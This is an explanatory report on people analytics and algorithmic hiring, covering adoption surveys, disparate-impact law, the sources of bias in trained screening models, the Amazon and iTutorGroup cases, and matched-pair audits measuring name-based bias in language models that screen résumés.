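# People analytics and algorithmic decisions at work: discrimination and error in hiring, project assignment and promotion

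## How do employers use data to decide whom to hire, staff and promote?

People analytics is the use of data and statistics about applicants and employees to inform decisions about them. The data may be as old-fashioned as exam grades or as new as a record of every call a worker takes, and the decisions range from whom to interview to whom to dismiss. Algorithmic decision-making is when the output of a rule or model makes such a decision or strongly shapes it, whether or not a person approves the result. People analytics is a way of managing (Giermindl, Strich and colleagues, 2021, *The dark sides of people analytics*) rather than a particular technology, so a personnel office can practise it with a spreadsheet.

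Employers scored people long before the term "people analytics" existed. Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the lawsuit that shaped American law on the subject, concerned a power company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test as a condition of employment. In *Promise versus reality* (2022), McCartney and Fu searched ranked management journals for articles on people analytics. The earliest they found dated from 2011, and 37 of the 46 they kept appeared from 2017 onwards. Google is a standard early example of the practice. Its people analytics team estimated each candidate's likelihood of success from biographical data, personality data and employee attitudes, and the company later tried a formula for promotions.

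Scholars still disagree about what counts as people analytics. Some include any personnel statistic, while others include only work that links facts about people to business results. Under the narrower definition, a staff turnover rate of 12% would be a metric, but a model of who leaves and why would qualify as analytics. More than half of the articles that McCartney and Fu reviewed also raised the problem of how little evidence there is that people analytics improves anything.

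### From job advert to promotion

To show where employers use data, this section follows Ruth, an invented applicant who wants to be a claims analyst at a large insurance company. Few employers use software at every step she will pass through, but the tools are real. *Select Issues* (2023) describes many of them. This guidance, since withdrawn, came from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination.

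The use of data starts before Ruth does anything. A recruiter writes the advert and sets a budget, then software chooses the websites and audiences more or less on its own, based on the job's title and location and the response to earlier adverts. If the software never shows Ruth the advert, she won't appear in anyone's statistics.

An applicant fills in a form that collects her work history, qualifications, right to work and available hours. Employers usually use this information to decide whether she goes through to the next stage. Some use a chatbot that asks candidates about their qualifications and rejects those who miss a preset requirement, without anyone at the company having to look at their applications.

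The next step is the résumé screen. Software first sorts the résumé's text into fields such as employer, dates and skills. It then looks for keywords or works out how well the applicant matches the job, and returns a score or a ranking. A recruiter reads from the top of the list. If 400 people apply and the recruiter stops after 40, the applicant in 180th place has no more chance of getting the job than one the filter removed, though there may be no record that anyone rejected her.

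At the interview stage, employers use more personal data. Some video-interview products have evaluated candidates on their facial expressions and speech patterns. Other products use a game or test to produce a "job fit" score, which may cover personality, aptitude, cognitive skills or "cultural fit". Newer tools transcribe and summarize the interview. The hiring manager then chooses a candidate based on the score or summary and her own impression.

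Once Ruth is hired, her employer collects data about her every day. Software can match her skills, calendar and past output to the work that needs doing. It may suggest her for a project and let a team leader decide, or it may assign her directly. By the end of the year the company has a record of the tasks she completed, how fast she worked and perhaps the tone of her calls. Her manager sees some of this while writing her yearly rating, often next to a target or leaderboard that the software maintains. For a promotion, a manager or committee draws up a shortlist from several years of ratings, sometimes together with a prediction of her potential.

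Each of these steps affects the next. Ruth's rating depends partly on which projects she got, and her promotion depends on her rating. The employer may then use her record to train the software that screens later applicants.

### Rules, trained models and language models

Three quite different kinds of system can sit behind the same score on a recruiter's screen.

The oldest method is a fixed rule. For example, someone at an insurer decides that a claims analyst needs two years' experience and a certain licence, and the software applies that test to every candidate. The rule may be bad, but anyone with access to the settings can read it.

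The second kind is a model trained on past personnel data. A developer takes the records of earlier applicants or employees and picks a past outcome, called the label, for the model to predict, such as "was hired" or "was rated highly". The training procedure finds which features of the records went with the label, and how strongly. The finished model then gives Ruth a high score if she resembles the people who had that outcome. The developer chooses the data and the label but leaves the criteria at least partly to the computer. The EEOC treated this reliance on the computer to set criteria as the usual meaning of "AI" in employment.

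The third and newest is a large language model, an AI model trained on text that can read a résumé and return a score, ranking or recommendation. The insurer may not train anything itself. It supplies the job description, Ruth's résumé and a prompt, which is a written instruction such as "rate this candidate from 1 to 10 for this job and explain why". The insurer can read the prompt, but it has no comparable way to see how the model got from the prompt to a 7. The model also gives fluent reasons for its score, but those reasons are more generated text, not a log of the calculation.

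Products combine these three methods. One might reject some applicants with a fixed rule, rank the rest with a trained model and use a language model to write a paragraph about each of the top twenty.

Most employers buy such systems from the vendors that build them, though large firms sometimes build their own. A manager can also paste a résumé into a general-purpose chatbot without telling anybody. One vendor can serve many employers. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) relays a trade-press report that Stanford researchers studied 4 million applications that a single vendor's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The EEOC advised that an employer could in many cases be liable for a discriminatory test that somebody else had designed, even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the test was fine.

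### How common these tools are

Published adoption figures run from about one in seven firms to practically all of them, largely because they count different things.

The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional association, surveyed HR professionals in the US and elsewhere in December 2025 for its report *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, the most common use. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had adopted AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Most of the use was for routine tasks such as parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job adverts. These figures are rough because SHRM drew the sample from its own research panel and did not weight it. The report also gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

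Reported use of software to manage workers after hiring is higher, but the definition is also broader. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "algorithmic management" for software that fully or partly automates tasks managers used to do, with or without AI. Even an electronic shift planner counts. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The narrower figures are more relevant to someone in Ruth's position. Adoption of tools that evaluate workers was 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all the countries, more firms had tools to reward good performance (23%) than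 to punish poor performance (14%). American firms were the exception, with high adoption of every type.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is in Europe depend heavily on the question asked. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compared several surveys. A 2024 survey of workers put the share affected at 42.3%, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark, while Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion poll, put it at 51.3%. A survey of enterprises found that only 14.5% of firms used it. The figure for firms may be lower because a few large firms employ many people and because managers may not think of a rota system as an algorithm. A study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) for Euronews, estimated that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

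SelectSoftware Reviews, a site that compares software, calls AI adoption in hiring "nearly universal". It cites a survey by the staffing company Insight Global in which 99% of American hiring managers said their company used AI in some capacity, which could include uses as minor as drafting an email. Firms that sell recruitment services or software also have an interest in making employers feel they are behind. But some vendors report more limited adoption. Avature, which sells recruiting software, found in 2026 that 51% of the organisations it surveyed were still exploring or piloting AI and only 11% had built it into core HR processes, according to Chain Store Age.

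Almost nothing is known about how many employers use each of the three kinds of system. SHRM asked about tasks and the OECD about managerial functions, so their surveys can count a keyword rule and a trained model in the same category.

### Why employers want them

The first reason employers use software to screen applicants is volume. If an advert draws 1,000 applications and a recruiter spends three minutes on each, the first reading alone takes 50 hours. In practice nobody spends that long, so without software, a tired person often skims the applications or they go unread. Software also costs little more for each additional résumé.

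Employers are also attracted to data because it can make decisions more consistent. Two recruiters may disagree about the same candidate, and one recruiter may judge the same candidate differently on different days, but a fixed rule applies the same test to everyone. This encourages the hope that software will be less prejudiced than people, because it has no school loyalties or dislike of certain accents. Giermindl and colleagues found this hope throughout the research literature, along with two further assumptions: that past data can predict how people will behave, and that a company can optimise its staff much as it optimises materials and processes. They regard all three as largely unchallenged.

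In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use algorithmic management tools said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Among all users, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

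These are impressions, and 56% of respondents to the SHRM survey did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded. While 87% said AI had improved their efficiency, half said it had not improved their decision-making. The evidence that AI speeds up work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads to better choices.

### Two kinds of discrimination, and a ratio

Whether a tool treats people fairly is partly a legal question, and two concepts are central to it. Both concern protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

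Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as the insurer would if it told its software to mark down women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended it. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in the Duke Power case. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the company's requirements kept out black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants and had no significant relation to doing the job well. European law makes roughly the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

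To look for disparate impact one starts by counting. Say 200 men and 100 women apply for Ruth's job, and 60 of the men and 18 of the women pass the résumé screen. The selection rate is the share of a group that passes a given stage, so it is 60/200, or 30%, for men and 18/100, or 18%, for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

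Under the four-fifths rule in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. The ratio here would have reached 0.8 if 24 women had passed.

A ratio of 0.6 is a warning sign, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the screen is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicants may answer that an equally good method would have excluded fewer women. The ratio alone can also be misleading. If only 20 men and 10 women had applied, and 6 men and 2 women had passed, the ratio would be 0.67, well under the 0.8 threshold, yet one more successful woman would make the pass rates equal. In a large sample, the ratio can be above the threshold even when the gap is very unlikely to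 be due to chance. If 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,600 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.87, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a million times. The Guidelines allow for both cases by having agencies consider statistical significance as well. In the earlier example with 300 applicants and a ratio of 0.6, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in forty.

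When applicants go through several stages, as Ruth did, the ratios from each stage multiply. If women pass each of four stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, no single stage falls below the four-fifths threshold, but women get through the whole process at only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, times the men's rate. So it makes sense to check the whole process first, as the EEOC did in 1978, and then the individual stages if the overall ratio is too low. A vendor that tests only its own stage cannot check the whole process.

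An employer cannot always fix a gap in selection rates between groups by changing the results. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and it threw out the scores for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the department had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. Employers have more room to change a tool before anyone takes the test. Developers of a trained model usually produce several versions of about equal accuracy, and the EEOC saw this as an advantage because an employer could pick one with a smaller gap.

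In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that disparate impact should serve only to detect probable intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. But Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and an opinion cannot repeal it. A lawyer told SHRM that private plaintiffs can still sue on that ground.

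### Whether the score measures anything

Selection rates show who gets through, but not whether they were the right people. That is a question of validity, meaning how well a score predicts or reflects performance in the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says the question to ask of any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

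The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related evidence is statistical and shows that people with higher scores do the job better. Content evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as when the insurer gives Ruth a file of old claims to assess. For construct evidence, the employer has to establish that a trait such as conscientiousness matters for claims analysts and that its questionnaire measures that trait.

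A hiring tool can have validity or equal selection rates without having both. A lottery would tend to pass men and women at the same rate but would have no validity. A claims exercise might predict performance very well and still pass one group at 0.7 times the rate of another. The Guidelines require proof of validity only where a procedure has a disparate impact, so they don't require it for a useless screen that rejects all groups at the same rate, even if the screen turns away many good analysts.

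According to the EEOC's 1978 text, evidence that justifies using a score as a pass mark may not justify ranking people by that score. A test that can tell an incompetent candidate from a competent one may not be able to tell the 40th best from the 41st, the point at which Ruth's recruiter stopped reading.

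## How can a score disadvantage a group when nobody intends it?

A trained model gives higher scores to people who resemble past successes, so a developer with no prejudice can build a tool that rejects one group more often. This can happen simply because the records understate the group's work or leave out some of its members. Several mechanisms can have this effect, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

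### Biased labels

Suppose Ruth's insurer wants to hire good claims analysts. No database records who is "good", so the insurer trains a model to predict which employees their managers rated highly. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses nearly the same example and warns that performance reviews often mark some groups lower than their work deserves.

Take 1,000 employees in group A and 1,000 in group B, with 300 good performers in each. Managers give a high rating to 90% of the good performers in group A but to only 70% of those in group B, and they never give one to anybody else. The records then show 270 good performers in group A and 210 in group B, or 27% and 21%. A model that reproduces the records perfectly passes the two groups at those rates, so the impact ratio is:

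21% ÷ 27% = 0.78

That is below the four-fifths threshold, even though the groups are equally good at the job. To check whether the model makes more mistakes about group B, the insurer might compare the model's output with the ratings. It would find no mistakes in either group, because the model reproduces the ratings exactly. Measured against actual performance, the model misses 30 good analysts in group A and 90 in group B, but the insurer has no record of actual performance.

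Many standard fairness checks treat the recorded labels as true, so they can miss bias in the labels themselves. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on such checks commonly admit that the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models the problem by giving each good candidate from one group a fixed probability of being recorded as a bad one. These errors all run in one direction, so they don't average out.

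Researchers can sometimes measure the harm when they know how much of a gap between groups comes from the employers. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Models that looked unbiased on the usual measures had a gap of 10 percentage points once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. Under some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

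### Proxies, and why deleting the trait does not work

Keeping the protected trait out of the data would remove the gap if the insurer's model had no other way to tell group A from group B. The model would learn that managers had recognised 80% of good performers overall, and it would pass 24% of each group. It can reproduce the 27% and 21% only if something else in the record separates the groups.

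Most records contain many proxies, which are permitted pieces of data, such as a college or postcode, that reveal a protected trait. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) lists many examples. Names and languages on a résumé are linked to migration background. Gaps in employment are linked to sex, because women do more of the caring for relatives. Distance from the workplace can be linked to race, because past discrimination shaped where people live.

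An employer could also delete the proxies, but it would have trouble deciding which ones. A graduation year, a first job title and membership of a student society may each be a weak clue, yet together they can identify a group fairly well. Some proxies also carry information an employer may reasonably want. A five-year gap in employment, for example, means less recent experience. An employer that never records the trait also can't calculate an impact ratio, so it may not notice a disparity that remains.

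Proxies can disadvantage a group even when the labels are accurate. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works this out for a matched-pair audit, a test that compares the results of applications identical except for one cue. For a linear model, the gap between the two scores is the sum, over all features, of how much the cue changes each feature times the model's weight on it. The weights depend on what went with success in the training data. If changing "chess club" to "women's chess club" changes any feature with a nonzero weight, the score can change, even if the performance records were fair. A biased label adds a second term to the gap, which grows with the bias.

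### Records only of people who were hired

The insurer knows how its employees performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done. What follows depends on the label.

If the label is "was hired", the model learns to copy the hiring managers, including any prejudice they had. If the label is later performance, the model can instead favour the group that managers discriminated against, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with the case of a manager who sets a higher bar for black applicants. For example, he might interview many applicants with the same résumé and hire white applicants who score 5 or more but black applicants only if they score 7 or more. If interview scores help predict performance, the black employees with that résumé will do better work on average than the white ones. A model trained on résumés and race, or a good proxy for race, but not on interview scores will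 then predict better performance for black applicants, and this advantage grows with the manager's bias against them.

This reversal requires accurate records of performance. If the same manager writes the ratings, his higher bar at hiring raises the scores for black applicants while his harsh ratings lower them, and the net effect could go either way. The reversal also requires enough people, because the average performance of only three hires from a group is very weak evidence of how other applicants from that group would perform.

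### Measurements that work less well for some groups

A measurement can be fair on average and still be noisier for one group. Some online job platforms have detailed profiles of people who log in often and sparse profiles of people who don't. Fabris and colleagues note that people with sparse profiles do worse because of the missing data, and that poorly served groups may then use the platform even less. Psychometric tests can also be less accurate for some groups, and speech recognition in interviews may mishear some accents.

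Noise matters most near the top of a list. Say the average test score is 60 in both groups and two applicants each score 80. The test is highly reliable for group A, meaning that the same person gets nearly the same score on another day, but much less so for group B. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best estimate of a person's true level is the group average plus that fraction of the distance above it:

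Group A: 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 78

Group B: 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70

If the cut-off is 75, a model that can tell the groups apart will pass the first applicant and reject the second. The model's estimates are correct given the data it has, but the bad test puts excellent people in group B at a disadvantage.

### An accurate record of the wrong thing

Sometimes the records are accurate and fair but measure something other than good work. Replacing staff is expensive, so an employer might train its model to predict who will stay for two years, which payroll data record almost perfectly. But according to Fabris and colleagues, groups who face more discrimination and harassment at work may leave sooner, so a model that favours long tenure will give them lower scores.

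In Ruth's case, women in one office might have left quickly because of an abusive team leader. The tenure model would then lower the scores of women who applied later, and the team leader would still be there. Auditing the data for errors wouldn't find this problem, because the data would be accurate. The employer has to ask whether tenure is what the job needs.

### Feedback and small gaps that compound

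Hiring decisions become the next model's training data. Performance records eventually show which analysts were wrongly hired, but not which applicants were wrongly rejected. If the first model underrates a group, the data may therefore never correct the error.

Feedback widens a gap when each round adds a new loss, for example because managers underrate group B again or because discouraged applicants stop applying. A model that exactly copies last year's decisions keeps the gap as it was. Feedback can also help a group. Fabris and colleagues suggest that better representation of a group may raise job satisfaction and bring in more applicants from it.

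Gaps also build up within a single round of hiring, as in the earlier four-stage example. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the insurer, and women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen (50% and 45%) | 500 | 450 |
| Test (40% and 36%) | 200 | 162 |
| Interview (30% and 27%) | 60 | 44 |

The overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73, so women were half of the applicants but are 42% of the new hires. If the insurer's next model learns to prefer people like its recent hires, it will learn from a group that is 42% women.

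In real cases, these mechanisms combine. Fabris and colleagues describe a hypothetical mother with a migration background who is looking for hotel work. Job adverts don't reach her, her incomplete profile ranks low, recruiters filter for a degree she lacks, and interview software can't process her accent. Together, these steps leave her with few interviews.

### When many employers use the same vendor

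If ten insurers all buy their screening tool from the same vendor, whatever lowered Ruth's score at the first may lower it at the other nine. If each insurer screened in its own way, she would miss out on only one job because of one strange rejection.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had the data to examine this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the 156-employer study covered in the trade press. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The data cover 1,746 positions from late 2018 to 2022. The models recommended 58% of applications, and the researchers treat the rest as rejections because recruiters facing about 2,400 applications per position were unlikely to look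 at them.

Across all positions combined, no group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, which agrees with the vendor's published analysis. But employers hire for one position at a time. Of the 772 positions with enough applicants to test, 82 had a ratio for black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of black applicants' applications went to those positions. This happened even though the games contained no overt demographic information and the vendor aimed to remove bias from each model. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the true extent is uncertain.

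The second finding is that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions had been unrelated, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, only about 3% would have been rejected every time. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is only about 20 people.

The applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, which helps explain the pattern. In a simulation, researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Still, applicants would have needed about 25 applications, spread over plausible jobs, to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

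It is harder to tell how much of this is the vendor's fault. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than chance predicts. But that experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even ten excellent, unrelated tests would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

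Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms are as harmful as people fear. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. If Ruth comes second at the first insurer, she may come first at the next, because the winner has left the pool. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way. They add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination.

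Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about how many people miss out, so one could still object to who misses out and why. They retell the story of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms. Behm's job applications failed repeatedly, and he eventually learned that the companies all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have picked up on his mental health condition. Other people presumably got those jobs, but that doesn't help Behm. Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more persuasive, that several different algorithms together hold more information than one, so the others can offset an error in any one of them.

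### Definitions of fairness that conflict

So far this report has mostly used "fair" to mean similar selection rates. Researchers also use several other definitions, and the following example shows why one tool can meet some and fail others.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 20 |
| Able, and passed | 32 | 16 |
| Not able, but passed | 8 | 4 |
| Total passed | 40 | 20 |

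Equal opportunity requires that able people have the same chance of passing in each group. The tool meets this criterion, because 80% of able men and 80% of able women pass. A pass also means the same thing for both groups, since 80% of the men and 80% of the women who pass can do the job. But the tool fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because women pass at half the rate of men (an impact ratio of 0.5). It also fails equalized odds, which requires that both able and unable people have the same chance of passing in each group. Among people who can't do the job, 13% of men pass but only 5% of women.

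Better engineering can't remove the conflict entirely. If 40 men and 20 women can do the job, a perfect tool would pass exactly those 60 people. To pass 30 of each, the employer would have to reject 10 men who can do the job and accept 10 women who can't. When the share of able applicants differs between groups, somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

The choice also depends on the label, because "able" here means rated able in the records. In the insurer's case the two groups were equally able, and an ideal model would pass 300 people from each. An auditor who trusted the managers' ratings would count 30 mistakes in group A's favour and 90 in group B's, and would wrongly conclude that the model was biased towards group B.

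Matched-pair audits use another definition, counterfactual fairness, under which a decision shouldn't change when only the protected trait does. It doesn't require similar selection rates, so a tool can pass this test and still fail the four-fifths rule. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ran nine measures on one résumé-ranking system with 100 invented candidates (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). Changes in score and in who made the shortlist were within tolerance for every trait they varied, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. One of these was for the neutral version of the résumés, so some borderline results may have nothing to do with bias. Because measures can disagree, a vendor could make a flawed tool look acceptable by reporting only the most favorable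 one.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting model

The best-known case of learned bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the case for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five anonymous people familiar with the project.

According to these people, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen began work in 2014. The team wanted software that could find promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

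By 2015 Amazon realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not neutral between the sexes. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and the results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

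Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", and it declined to comment on the technical problems. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but had never relied on them alone.

It is well established that Amazon built and dropped such a tool. The account of its bias rests on the anonymous sources, whom the company did not contradict. But the report includes no models, data or test results, and it gives no impact ratio or count of women who lost an opportunity. It also doesn't name the two colleges. No court or regulator made findings about the tool.

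The report also doesn't say what label the models were trained to predict. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, which Goodman wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This is plausible, but a mostly male set of résumés isn't enough by itself to make a model penalize the word "women's". If the label had been "was hired" and women had been hired at the same rate as men, the models would not have penalized the word on average. Either Amazon's past decisions had favored men or the models gave higher scores to résumés that resembled those of a mostly male group, and outsiders can't tell which.

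### iTutorGroup's birth-date rule

The second case involved no machine learning. iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied and was immediately rejected. About a day later, in what amounted to a matched-pair audit, she applied again with identical information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to the EEOC's complaint as HR Dive reported it.

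The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women from about 55 and men from about 60. It alleged that more than 200 qualified Americans had lost the chance of a job because of their age. If true, this was disparate treatment, since somebody had to write the rule. The alleged rule also treated the sexes differently.

iTutorGroup denied all of it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) records the company's position that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age-discrimination statute does not protect. The decree is a settlement that a judge approved. It contains no admission and no findings of fact. Under its terms, as the EEOC (2023) announced, the company paid $365,000, which comes to at most about $1,800 each for 200 people. The decree also bans the company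 from screening tutor applicants by age or asking for their birth dates before a job offer. By then iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so most of the remaining conditions apply only if it starts again.

Many people called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement, partly because the agency encouraged the link. When the EEOC (2022) announced the suit, Burrows, then its chair, called the case an example of why it had started an initiative on artificial intelligence. But as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out, the complaint alleged only that the form asked for a date of birth and that the software rejected people above certain ages, which a spreadsheet could do.

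The court never tested the central allegation. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence first on whether the tutors were employees and then on the rejected applicants. They settled before the second phase, and a confidentiality order covered what they exchanged. The public record therefore doesn't show the software's settings, who chose the age limits or why.

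## Do language models that screen résumés favour some names over others?

When Wendy Pincus applied to iTutorGroup a second time with a later date of birth, she ran a matched-pair audit with a single pair. One pair proves little, because a recruiter may treat the same application differently on different days. Researchers therefore use thousands of pairs, usually changing only the name, and count how often each version succeeds. Over that many pairs, chance differences even out, and any remaining gap must come from the name.

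This test is easy to run on language models because researchers don't have to apply for real jobs and wait for callbacks. Many teams have run it, with conflicting results. Most recent audits find small gaps, more often in favour of women and Black applicants than against them, but the same model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another.

### The gap among employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Half carried distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half African-American ones, such as Jamal Jones. Résumés with white names got one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 with African-American names. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years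 of experience. A stronger résumé also raised callbacks more for white names than for African-American ones.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used a much larger experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), in which employers received 83,000 applications from invented applicants. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Racial gaps also varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

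These gaps look different as ratios. One callback in 10 against one in 15 is a difference of about three percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. Kline and colleagues' ratio is about 0.92, because large employers contacted a much larger share of applicants. Both experiments measured employers' responses, including the effect of any software they used. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which company powered the hiring website, and they thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some employers discriminated more than others.

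### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design but replaced the employer with a language model. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in a pair differed only in name, with identical education, work history, age and sex. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each of 14 models, released between 2023 and 2026, judged every applicant separately.

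The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both members of a pair the same answer in 22,628 cases. These pairs cancel out, so the gap depends only on the others. In 953 pairs only the applicant with the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name did:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If the name made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would have divided roughly evenly. Chance would rarely produce a difference above 75, and the actual difference was 510.

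To test for gender bias, the researchers made 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. GPT-3.5-turbo passed only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. No other model significantly favoured white names or men. The table shows the gap in percentage points and the favoured group.

| Model | Yes answers (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
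| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 white | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | none detected | 5.80 women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61 Black | 1.85 women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 3.01 Black | 0.84 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70 Black | 0.41 women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | none detected | 0.53 women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 0.37 Black (weak) | none detected |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | none detected | 0.68 women |
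| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04 Black | 2.12 women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 0.40 Black (weak) | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04 Black | 0.63 women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | none detected | none detected |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 0.67 Black | 0.18 women (weak) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60 Black | 0.67 women |

"Weak" marks a gap that is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Without that correction, a researcher who tests 14 unbiased models has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" gap.

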